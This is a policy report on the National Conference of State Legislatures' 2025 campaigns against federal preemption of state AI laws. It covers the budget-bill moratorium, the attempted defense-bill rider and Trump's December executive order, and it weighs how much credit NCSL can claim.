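# The National Conference of State Legislatures against federal preemption of state AI laws: the 2025 defense bill and executive order

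## What NCSL is, what preemption means, and the first attempt to block state AI laws

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is the bipartisan association of US state and territorial legislatures and their staff. It does research for them, holds a large annual meeting and lobbies the federal government on their behalf. During 2025 it lobbied against several federal measures meant to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Congress first considered a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in that summer's budget bill. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding a ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against such laws.

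Trump argued that the country needs one federal standard because a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" would let China catch up, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NCSL replied that states had legislated while Congress had not, and that they should stay free to keep legislating.

### Whom NCSL speaks for

NCSL dates from 1 January 1975. It is funded by dues from the states and by grants and contracts, which brought in nearly $16 million in fiscal year 2024, as chief executive Tim Storey reported in NCSL's *Executive Committee Winter Meeting* (2025). Under its bylaws, NCSL's members are the legislatures of the states, the District of Columbia, and the territories and commonwealths. Its governing Executive Committee has 63 members: 41 legislators, 21 legislative staff and one nonvoting member for foreign affiliates. The top posts alternate between the two major parties. In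 the spring of 2025 the president was Wayne Harper, a Utah Republican, and the president-elect was Marcus Evans, an Illinois Democrat.

NCSL takes positions on public policy at its annual business meeting. Each jurisdiction has one vote regardless of population, staff have none, and a position needs the support of three-quarters of the jurisdictions that answered the latest quorum call. A proposal that appeals to only one party will struggle to get that much support, which gives NCSL's positions some weight as bipartisan statements. But a quorum is only 20 jurisdictions, so 15 votes could in principle be enough, and the legislators who attend decide how their state votes without their legislature debating the question first.

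A position adopted this way guides NCSL's lobbying but does not bind any legislature, and neither does a letter from NCSL's officers. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* explains that NCSL's directives and resolutions express preferences about federal policy and are not model bills for states to pass. A legislator whose state voted for one of these positions can still favor a national AI law.

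The officers' mandate on AI came from a resolution NCSL adopted in August 2024. Tabin, who leads NCSL's technology lobbying in Washington, told a Vermont House committee that the vote was unanimous (*Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, 2025). The text that went to the meeting, printed in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024), was fairly mild. It warned that federal preemption "could interfere with state efforts" and urged Congress to consult the states and leave them able to pass their own laws.

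Under NCSL's rules of procedure, a resolution lapses after a year unless members reaffirm it, while a directive stays in force subject to periodic review. In August 2025 NCSL turned its AI resolution into a directive and made the wording stronger. The new text, in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025), "strongly opposes any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration" to preempt state AI laws. NCSL therefore had firmer backing for its statements in November and December than for its letters in the spring.

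NCSL also has a more general directive, the federalism policy in its *Consent Calendar* (2025), which accepts preemption where there is substantial justification, compelling need and broad consensus.

### What counts as preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Adkins and Pepper (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, trace it to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, and implied when the override follows from the structure and purpose of the federal law. An earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), describes two forms of implied preemption. Field preemption applies when federal rules are so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains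 for state rules. Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

The argument over AI uses the word more loosely, for at least four things that work differently.

**A federal standard can replace state law.** Congress writes a rule and bars the states from departing from it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does this for parts of credit reporting. NCSL says it does not oppose preemption in limited areas of credit reporting, but it wants Congress to restore state power over the sale of consumer information for prescreened offers. In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft of this type for AI, the Great American AI Act. It would create a nationwide regulatory framework, according to WLF (2026). Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has already given it, can set such a standard.

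**A moratorium with no federal standard** bars states from enforcing their laws for a set number of years without putting anything in their place. The House version of the 2025 budget bill is an example. This too needs an act of Congress.

**A condition on federal money** leaves state law valid, but a state that keeps or enforces that law loses a grant. The Senate's version of the same budget bill took this form. Congress sets the conditions on the money it appropriates, so adding one ordinarily requires Congress to act here also. That limit is not always clear, because agencies also write terms into the grants they administer and may read an old statute as allowing a new term.

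A **lawsuit** can claim that existing federal law, or the Constitution itself, already overrides a state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), as Bona Law recounts, the Supreme Court held that federal immigration law preempted an Arizona law penalizing undocumented immigrants who worked without authorization. A suit needs no new act of Congress, which makes it attractive to a president whose bills have stalled. But the challenger must base the claim on a federal law or constitutional provision and persuade a court. Because there is no general federal statute on AI, a challenger may have to rely on arguments such as the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce even where Congress has not legislated. The executive order of December 2025 relies partly on lawsuits.

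An objection to one of these often doesn't apply to another. For instance, the concern that Congress would leave a regulatory vacuum is a strong argument against a moratorium but hardly one against a federal standard with substantive requirements.

### How much the states were legislating

In a press release of 14 May, NCSL (2025) counted about 550 AI bills introduced that session in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. By November, NCSL figures cited by MeriTalk covered all 50 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C., and 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 laws. Dividing the number of laws by the May count would not give a success rate, because the May count excludes bills filed later.

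Not all of the "about 100 laws" set new rules for AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector development and deployment of AI. Of the 210 such bills it counts in 42 states, 20 had passed. For a company worried about a patchwork of state rules, 20 is probably closer to the number of laws the 2025 sessions added. Laws from earlier years also apply. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that a moratorium would have blocked at least 200 automation-related laws, from bans on AI deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

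### The 10-year moratorium in the budget bill

House Republicans introduced the moratorium late on Sunday 11 May 2025, as part of a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems."

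It had exceptions, which Tabin went through for the Vermont committee. States could keep laws whose primary purpose and effect was to ease the deployment of AI, for instance by speeding up permits. They could also keep technology-neutral laws that treated AI like any other system doing the same job, and reasonable cost-based fees. Laws carrying criminal penalties were exempt too, so a state could still prosecute someone for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In Tabin's reading, states would have lost, among other things, civil rules on algorithmic bias, disclosure to consumers and the use of deepfakes, and possibly laws protecting children on social media.

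NCSL responded within two days, with a letter from Storey to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on Tuesday 13 May. A press release followed on 14 May, the day the committee voted to advance the moratorium after an amendment to remove it had failed. One of Storey's two main arguments concerned the authority of the states. His letter, quoted in Government Technology's *Lawmakers, CIOs Speak Out Against AI Regulation Moratorium*, argued that states had often led federal policy on technology and that a blanket ban would end the chance to test regulation through "localized experimentation". NCSL called the provision a significant overreach.

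This argument has limits as constitutional law. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, but Congress has wide power over interstate commerce, and a valid federal statute overrides a state one. NCSL concedes in its own federalism policy that preemption is sometimes warranted. In May, Tabin reported only that legal experts thought courts might review a moratorium. The argument is better read as one about how Congress should use its power. Its best support was then the lack of a federal standard, because the moratorium would have halted state experiments without putting a national rule in their place.

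Supporters saw the ten-year pause in state regulation as useful. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson on 20 May that the moratorium would "unlock America's full potential" in AI and establish clear federal leadership. But its text contained no federal rules for AI developers, so that leadership would have had to come from later legislation.

Storey also wrote that the moratorium "would certainly violate the Byrd Rule", because its principal purpose was to limit state legislatures rather than to save or spend money. This Senate rule lets senators strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if it has no budgetary effect, or if its budgetary effect is merely incidental to a change in policy.

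The House passed the bill on 22 May with the moratorium in it, and NCSL wrote again on 5 June, when the bill was in the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, recast the provision as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD). Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law with about $42.5 billion for grants to states to build high-speed internet networks. To get the money covered by the condition, a state would have to refrain from enforcing its AI laws. By late June the text used the term "temporary pause" instead of "moratorium", and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the Byrd Rule, had accepted the changes, as Axios (2025) reported.

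Storey's prediction was wrong about the provision as a whole, though it may well have been right about the House text. The moratorium survived the rule, but the rule pushed its sponsors from a flat ban toward a funding condition. That change exposed them to a new complaint, particularly from rural states.

The amount of money at stake was also disputed. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, charged that the bill held $42 billion "hostage". According to Pluribus News, the parliamentarian asked the committee to make clear that only $500 million in new funding could be affected. But Tech Policy Press pointed out that states could not draw most of their existing BEAD money without approvals from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that runs the program.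 The agency already attached new terms to its approvals, and it might have read the amendment broadly enough to attach the amendment's condition as well. Whether the full sum was at risk therefore depended on how the amendment was interpreted, but states had reason to take the risk seriously.

In a letter of 24 June to the Senate's leaders, NCSL (2025) urged every senator to reject the provision and its tie to BEAD funding, and asked Congress to work with states on AI "without coercion or federal overreach". The signers included Harper, Evans, Barry Usher, a Montana Republican, and Brian Patrick Kennedy, a Rhode Island Democrat, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. They wrote that the provision undermined cooperative federalism, endangered children's privacy and safety, and risked disrupting investment in infrastructure. The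 objection to coercion was stronger than the earlier appeal to state authority because it did not depend on anyone's view of AI regulation. A senator who wanted fewer state AI laws could still dislike putting his own state's broadband grants at risk to get them.

In the last days of the debate, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, produced another version that cut the period to five years. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision from the bill.

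That margin is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than it seems. Only one senator voted to keep the provision, so nearly everyone who had supported it must have voted to remove it. Some of them presumably objected more to this text, or to continuing a fight they expected to lose, than to overriding state law.

It is also hard to say what NCSL contributed. Forty state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors wrote to the Senate about it. More than 260 individual legislators from all 50 states signed a separate letter, reported by StateScoop, that was not an NCSL document. On 26 June six other associations of state and local government, including the National Association of Counties and the National League of Cities, sent congressional leaders a joint letter published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. NCSL did not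 sign it. The clearest trace of NCSL's own work is a sentence from its June letter, which Democrats put at the top of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. But Democrats already opposed the provision. The votes that had to change were Republican, and the 17 governors seem more likely to have influenced those, though NCSL's bipartisan list of signers may have helped slightly.

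## NCSL's campaign to keep preemption out of the defense bill

The Senate voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, but supporters of the moratorium kept looking for another bill to put it in. Senator Cruz pledged to reintroduce the idea and included it in an AI legislative framework he released in September, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 17 November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders were considering the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for this purpose. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said in the interview, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, republished.

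### Why the sponsors chose the defense bill

Congress passes the NDAA every year and few members want to vote against it, which makes it attractive to anyone with a proposal that might not pass alone. Once an unrelated provision, or rider, is in the final text, a member who dislikes it must accept it or oppose the whole defense bill. *Congress Gears Up for Yearend Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that such riders are common. In November 2025, the negotiators were also handling proposals on sanctions relief and federal housing policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

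The Byrd Rule applied to the summer's budget bill but does not apply to the NDAA, so supporters of the AI provision no longer had to present a ban on state laws as a condition on broadband money. But they could no longer pass it with the simple majority that reconciliation allows. They would now usually need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats.

They were also late. The House and the Senate had each passed a version of the NDAA, and neither preempted state AI laws. MacKenzie pointed this out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that fought the provision. Preemption could now be added only in the talks that merge the two versions into a final text. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees lead those talks. In 2025 they were Mike Rogers, an Alabama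 Republican, and Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, in the House, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, in the Senate.

This gave the armed-services leaders an easy way to refuse to add preemption to the defense bill. In the summer, the provision had already been in a different bill, and opponents had needed a Senate floor vote to remove it. Party leaders could have tried to overrule the armed-services leaders, but they would have risked delaying defense legislation that both parties wanted to finish before mid-December.

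### The push for a provision that nobody had published

Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). They worked with technology lobbyists and aimed in particular to head off new regulation in New York and California.

President Trump publicly joined the push for preemption on the evening of 18 November with a post calling for a single federal standard. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The post put pressure on Republicans, but it also showed that Trump would accept a separate bill. Jonathan Walter, a policy adviser at the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, told Quinlan that there had not been much advocacy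 yet from Senate Majority Leader John Thune or House Speaker Mike Johnson.

The sponsors did not publish the provision's text during the fight. MacKenzie noted in the first week that they had released nothing on its scope or length, and Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still described the text as unknown on 4 December, after Scalise had given up on including the provision in the defense bill. Press accounts therefore varied. Bloomberg Government said it would preempt "some state laws on AI", while Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, described a decade-long ban.

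The difference matters because a moratorium and a federal standard raise different objections. Trump had asked for a standard, but Quinlan described the language Scalise was promoting as a ban on enforcing state laws. Without a text, opponents could not list the state laws that would be preempted, and supporters could not show that federal rules would replace them. Members of Congress had little to judge the proposal by except the summer's moratorium, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1.

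### What NCSL did in November

Scalise's plan became public the same week NCSL held its Capital Forum, a meeting in Washington for state legislators and their staff. At the forum, NCSL's AI task force met and attendees discussed the states' role in regulating AI, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *The Council* (2025). The task force also held meetings in Congress as part of NCSL's mid-November Lobby Day. NCSL could therefore send state legislators to congressional offices while the armed-services leaders were still deciding what to add.

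More than 75 state legislators from both parties attended a White House meeting after the forum, according to NCSL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). NCSL describes a meeting with officials from numerous federal agencies and does not mention AI as a subject, so the meeting should not be counted as lobbying on the defense bill.

At the forum, NCSL also gave its Restoring the Balance Award to ten senators for championing the amendment that removed the summer moratorium. Six were Democrats, including Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. The four Republicans were Marsha Blackburn, Susan Collins, Roger Marshall and Lisa Murkowski. The award let NCSL praise Republicans who had sided with the states, just as their party's leaders were asking for preemption again. But it went to senators who already agreed with NCSL on preemption, and neither Wicker nor Reed received it.

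NCSL then wrote to the four armed-services leaders to oppose the provision. These leaders could keep it out of the bill without a vote. NCSL counts 37 formal letters and comments that it sent to Congress and the administration in 2025, on topics that included the AI moratorium.

On 20 November, NCSL president Marcus Evans, who had taken office in August, and president-elect Barry Usher said publicly that NCSL "strongly opposes any effort to override" state AI laws, whether by executive action or by an act of Congress (S&P Global, 2025). "The best path forward is partnership, not preemption," they added. A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked the day before.

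The opening words closely follow the directive that NCSL's members had adopted in August, so the officers had clear authority to speak for the organization. Because the directive opposes preemption of state AI laws in general, they could also respond before there was a text, though they could say little about the particular proposal. Evans and Usher argued that such attempts "undermine the democratic process" and ignored bipartisan work in the state legislatures, according to MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation* (2025). The claim about the democratic process is too broad if it covers every federal law, since Congress is elected too. It fits this case better, because the sponsors wanted to add a major change to a defense bill at the last stage without showing the public what it contained.

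### The other letters

Many others wrote to Congress in the same weeks, and news reports sometimes conflate their efforts. None of the following letters came from NCSL.

On 19 November, civil rights and consumer protection groups sent Demand Progress' *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption November 19* (2025) to the leaders of both parties in Congress and to all four armed-services leaders. On 24 November, 280 state lawmakers sent another letter, which they signed as individuals and not on behalf of NCSL. They were 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent from 43 states, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* (2025). MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) reported that they called the states "laboratories of democracy", which is close to NCSL's argument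 in May for local experiments.

On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to reject a moratorium, in a letter sent by their association (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). A day later, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, also objected, in particular to preempting the states before any federal framework was in place. The National League of Cities sent its own letter on behalf of local governments.

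Members of Congress also organized against preemption. Senators Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to their Democratic colleagues on 20 November, as MeriTalk reported. Their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published, went further than the state groups had and urged Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the NDAA itself. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, announced that a supermajority of its members had voted to oppose any preemption language in the bill. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York and 43 colleagues also wrote to the armed-services leaders, but Congresswoman Clarke's office (2025) announced that letter on 3 December, a day after Scalise had conceded.

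### How the provision failed

The provision met its first serious setbacks within days of Trump's post. Rogers told Politico that he would oppose adding it to the NDAA. He said that riders traditionally went into the bill when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agreed, and he understood that they did not agree here. The four corners are the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate committees that would normally handle a subject. Rogers's objection was procedural and did not depend on his view of state AI laws.

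Reed objected to the provision's substance, criticizing it as a giveaway to large technology companies that would wrongly diminish states' rights, the Washington Examiner reported at the end of that week. By about 21 November, one armed-services leader from each party had come out against the provision, for different reasons.

White House allies kept pressing for the preemption language over the Thanksgiving recess, and on 1 December House Republican leaders still wanted to add it, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025). The next day Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. He added that Republican leaders were looking at other places.

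Negotiators released the final text on Sunday 7 December, and it contained no moratorium, as Quinlan confirmed in *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. The House passed the bill that week, and the Senate was due to vote the week after, according to UBS. Trump signed the NDAA later that month, without the AI provision he had asked for.

### How much credit NCSL can claim

According to NCSL, the armed-services leaders blocked the provision after strong opposition from state lawmakers. NCSL later listed the issue among the year's achievements, writing that it and its members had "successfully pushed back against federal legislation" that would have preempted state authority over AI. That summary covers both the summer and autumn fights. It fairly describes the order of events, because state lawmakers had been objecting loudly since May, but at least four other explanations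 fit the same events.

Rogers gave committee procedure as the reason, and another dispute in the same bill supports his explanation. A repeal of sanctions on Syria had also stalled. It moved forward that week only after Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, dropped his objections, according to the Washington Examiner. So the negotiators seem to have given weight to the committees responsible for a subject, even when AI was not involved.

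The custom had a partisan effect, however, because it let the minority party's senior committee members obstruct provisions. For AI policy, one of those members would presumably have been Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. She had campaigned against the summer moratorium and was never likely to agree to preemption. NCSL had honored her for that campaign, but she had opposed the moratorium for her own reasons.

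**Republican division** is also well documented. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke out against the effort, according to a news report reposted in Spiegelstuff's *Technology States Fight Trump's AI Push* (2025). Belanger also counts Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida among the Republican critics. Their opposition made it harder for Scalise to present preemption as a party position, and in a closely divided House he could lose few Republican votes. This explanation allows NCSL the largest role, since Republican state legislators were well placed to reach Republicans in Congress. But these critics had their own reasons and platforms, and they did not need NCSL's help to take up the issue.

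**Democratic votes** probably mattered at least as much. Scalise told The Hill, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that the NDAA was a bill on which "you have to build a separate coalition". He did not name the Democrats, but with only 53 Republicans in the Senate, the bill was likely to need some Democratic votes. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had called the AI provision "a poison pill" on the first day. It is less clear how many Democrats would have voted against a defense bill over the provision. Markey and Warren asked their colleagues to commit to doing so, which suggests that they did not take it for granted.

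Others in the wider coalition also claimed credit. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the industry's renewed attempt had "activated a movement that clapped back", according to MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025). The timing limits both his claim and NCSL's, because Rogers and Reed had stated their objections before the 280 legislators, the attorneys general and the chief information officers sent their letters. The letters therefore cannot explain the first refusals, but they may help explain why the refusals held through Thanksgiving, when the White House and its allies were pressing hardest.

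NCSL was somewhat better placed to have had an influence than the later letter writers. Its forum and public statement fell in the same week as Rogers's objection, and its letter went to Rogers directly. This does not show that NCSL influenced the outcome, however. Rogers cited a disagreement among committees, not the views of state legislators. Reed did appeal to states' rights, as NCSL did, but he was a Democrat opposing a Republican proposal that he had already voted to strike in July.

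The most likely account combines these explanations. The sponsors lacked the Democratic votes and the consent of committee leaders that they needed, and their own party was too divided to force preemption through. These obstacles would probably have stopped a late addition with no public text even if NCSL had stayed silent. NCSL's work probably made refusal easier to defend, particularly for Republicans, who could point to a bipartisan body of state legislators that also opposed preemption.

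Some evidence could change that estimate. If other riders went into the final NDAA without the four corners' agreement, Rogers's procedural reason was not decisive and political pressure mattered more. A count of House Republicans' positions from late November would show whether Scalise lacked votes in his own party or only among Democrats. The best evidence of NCSL's own influence would be a statement from a negotiator or aide naming its letter or Lobby Day meetings as a reason for the decision, or a Republican's change of position after hearing from legislators in their home state.

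NCSL's influence is easier to trace in the figures others used. The Progressive Caucus supported its position with NCSL's count of the AI measures states had passed in 2025, and the Washington Examiner cited NCSL for the number of states that had legislated on AI. The count of measures helped opponents of preemption argue that a ban would override a large body of existing law. It could also help supporters of preemption, since Scalise and Trump were complaining about the number of different state rules.

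## The executive order and NCSL's charge of federal overreach

While House Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, the White House was preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 19 November 2025. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) dates the leak a day later and describes the draft as "apparently paused" afterward. Trump signed a revised version on 11 December. By then Scalise had given up on adding preemption to the defense bill, and the bill's final text had been public for four days.

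NCSL noted that the pause, which lasted only about three weeks, followed its lobbying. The dates support that, since Evans and Usher had objected on 20 November to both executive action and an act of Congress. But accounts of the pause do not connect it to NCSL. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that the delay came amid opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans. The White House may also have been waiting to see whether preemption in the defense bill would make an order unnecessary, which would explain why Trump signed the order so soon after that effort failed.

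The revisions to the draft order offer little evidence of NCSL's influence either. As Morrison Foerster pointed out, the final order limits what the White House may ask Congress to preempt, which the draft did not. But the final order kept, almost word for word, the draft's condition on broadband money, which threatened states more directly.

### What the order can and cannot do

Executive Order 14365 instructs federal officials but "does not itself preempt state laws", the lawyers VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) write in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*. MultiState (2025) likewise said that preemption would require action by Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It then assigns agencies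 tasks that differ considerably in legal force.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with this policy. According to S&P Global (2026), the Justice Department has pointed to a memo of 9 January 2026 establishing it. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The order gives the department no new grounds for suing, so although the task force can target a state law because it conflicts with the president's policy, a judge cannot strike the law down for that reason.

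The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones. The order does not define the word. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Being listed does not affect a law's validity, but other parts of the order depend on the list.

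One of these is the condition on BEAD broadband grants. By the same date, Commerce was to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband construction projects. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) puts these funds at roughly $21 billion nationwide. A state could lose its share even if no court had ruled against its law. But the condition applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a state that lost money could argue that the BEAD statute does not allow the condition.

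Agencies must review their other discretionary grants to determine whether they may require states not to pass conflicting AI laws, or not to enforce existing ones while the grant lasts. The order does not yet impose these conditions on any of those grants.

The order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a rule could override those laws if the FCC could show that Congress had given it the authority to preempt them. But the order requires only a proceeding, and the FCC's 90 days to open one do not start until Commerce publishes its list.

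The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban preempts state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs. A policy statement sets out how an agency interprets the law. It can make companies and legislators cautious, but a court does not have to agree with it.

Finally, the order directed two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the White House released a framework for Congress in March 2026. Legislation is the most likely route to broad preemption, but nothing changes until Congress passes a bill. The order bars the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting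 reforms).

These exemptions cover only the proposal to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. A state could not enforce that promise in court, because the order expressly creates no rights against the federal government.

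### NCSL's two responses

NCSL published an article on 15 December that called the order federal overreach. Four days later it signed a more measured response, NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), along with the U.S. Conference of Mayors, the National League of Cities, the Council of State Governments and NASCIO itself.

The December statement had wide support among state and local officials, but three of their other main national groups did not sign it: the National Governors Association, the National Association of Counties and the International City/County Management Association. The counties' association had signed a joint letter in June about the summer moratorium.

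The five signers wrote that the order overlooked years of bipartisan work in the states and moved away from "repeated calls for partnership", though they did not use the word "overreach". They also objected that it created uncertainty around federal funding, risked weakening protections for Americans and could lead to costly litigation. They asked the president to reconsider and proposed an Intergovernmental AI Working Group to identify where state experience could inform national policy.

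The administration's answer appears mostly in the order itself. In it, Trump repeats his complaint about a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, which he considers hardest on start-ups, and adds that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also contends that states increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He concludes that the administration must curb "the most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress sets a national standard. In a post that week, quoted in National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* (2025), he wrote that there must be "only One Rulebook" if the country is to keep its lead in AI.

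### Whether the order took power from the states

The order did not invalidate any state AI law, and legislatures could still pass new ones, so NCSL's charge is wrong if "overreach" means that the order stripped states of power. The task force is also hard to describe as overreach, because the Justice Department may ask a court to strike down a state law it considers unconstitutional, and the state can defend itself there.

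The charge is much stronger against the funding condition. Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws that year, and in the summer it had rejected a condition on this broadband program. The president then told the Commerce Department to attach one, as far as the law allowed. A legislature that wanted to keep its broadband money might repeal or soften a law that no court had found unlawful. The state would then have lost power in practice, even though it made the change itself.

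The administration can reply that the order reaches only leftover funds, only the most burdensome laws and only as far as existing statutes permit. The statutory limit matters most, because courts would decide how far it extends if a state sues. The limit to burdensome laws offers less protection while "onerous" has no definition. Without one, a legislature drafting a bill in January 2026 could not know whether the bill would cost its state money.

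The joint statement is more accurate than the article on this point. Its signers described an attempt to preempt state laws and said that protections might weaken, which fits an order that relies mainly on threats.

### The list and the broadband money

The signers' warning about uncertain funding has held up best. The Commerce Department was supposed to decide by 11 March 2026 which state laws were onerous and what funding states with such laws would lose. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported, in a version from about May, that the department had still not published its evaluation of state laws. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

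The broadband guidance was also delayed. Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), postponed it on 6 March. She cited the large volume of comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June she told a House subcommittee to expect it "this summer". On 3 September NTIA released a narrower notice that invited states to propose construction projects for newly identified locations without service and left other uses of the money to later guidance.

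That later guidance would also have to specify which states could not get remaining money because of onerous AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). NTIA indicated the next day that the guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

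The AI condition was only one cause of the delay. NTIA also had to decide what the leftover money could pay for, and states without notable AI laws were waiting too. The condition had not stopped the main construction grants either. Roll Call reported that by late August NTIA had approved every final proposal, though those from California and Illinois still needed another agency's approval. But the order created further uncertainty for states with AI laws that Commerce might consider onerous, because they might not qualify for the leftover money even after NTIA settled its permitted uses.

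By mid-June, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld other grants from any state over an AI law, according to ABC News.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado is the clearest test of the other two warnings, about litigation and weaker protections. Its 2024 law, SB24-205, was the only state law that Trump's order singled out. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 and imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that develop or use algorithms for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring.

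Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the suit. This appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

The department alleged that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by characteristics such as race and sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". If a court accepted this argument, other states could not pass the same provisions, but they would keep their general power to regulate AI. The department did not argue preemption, so the case provides little evidence about whether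 the order's theories of preemption would succeed.

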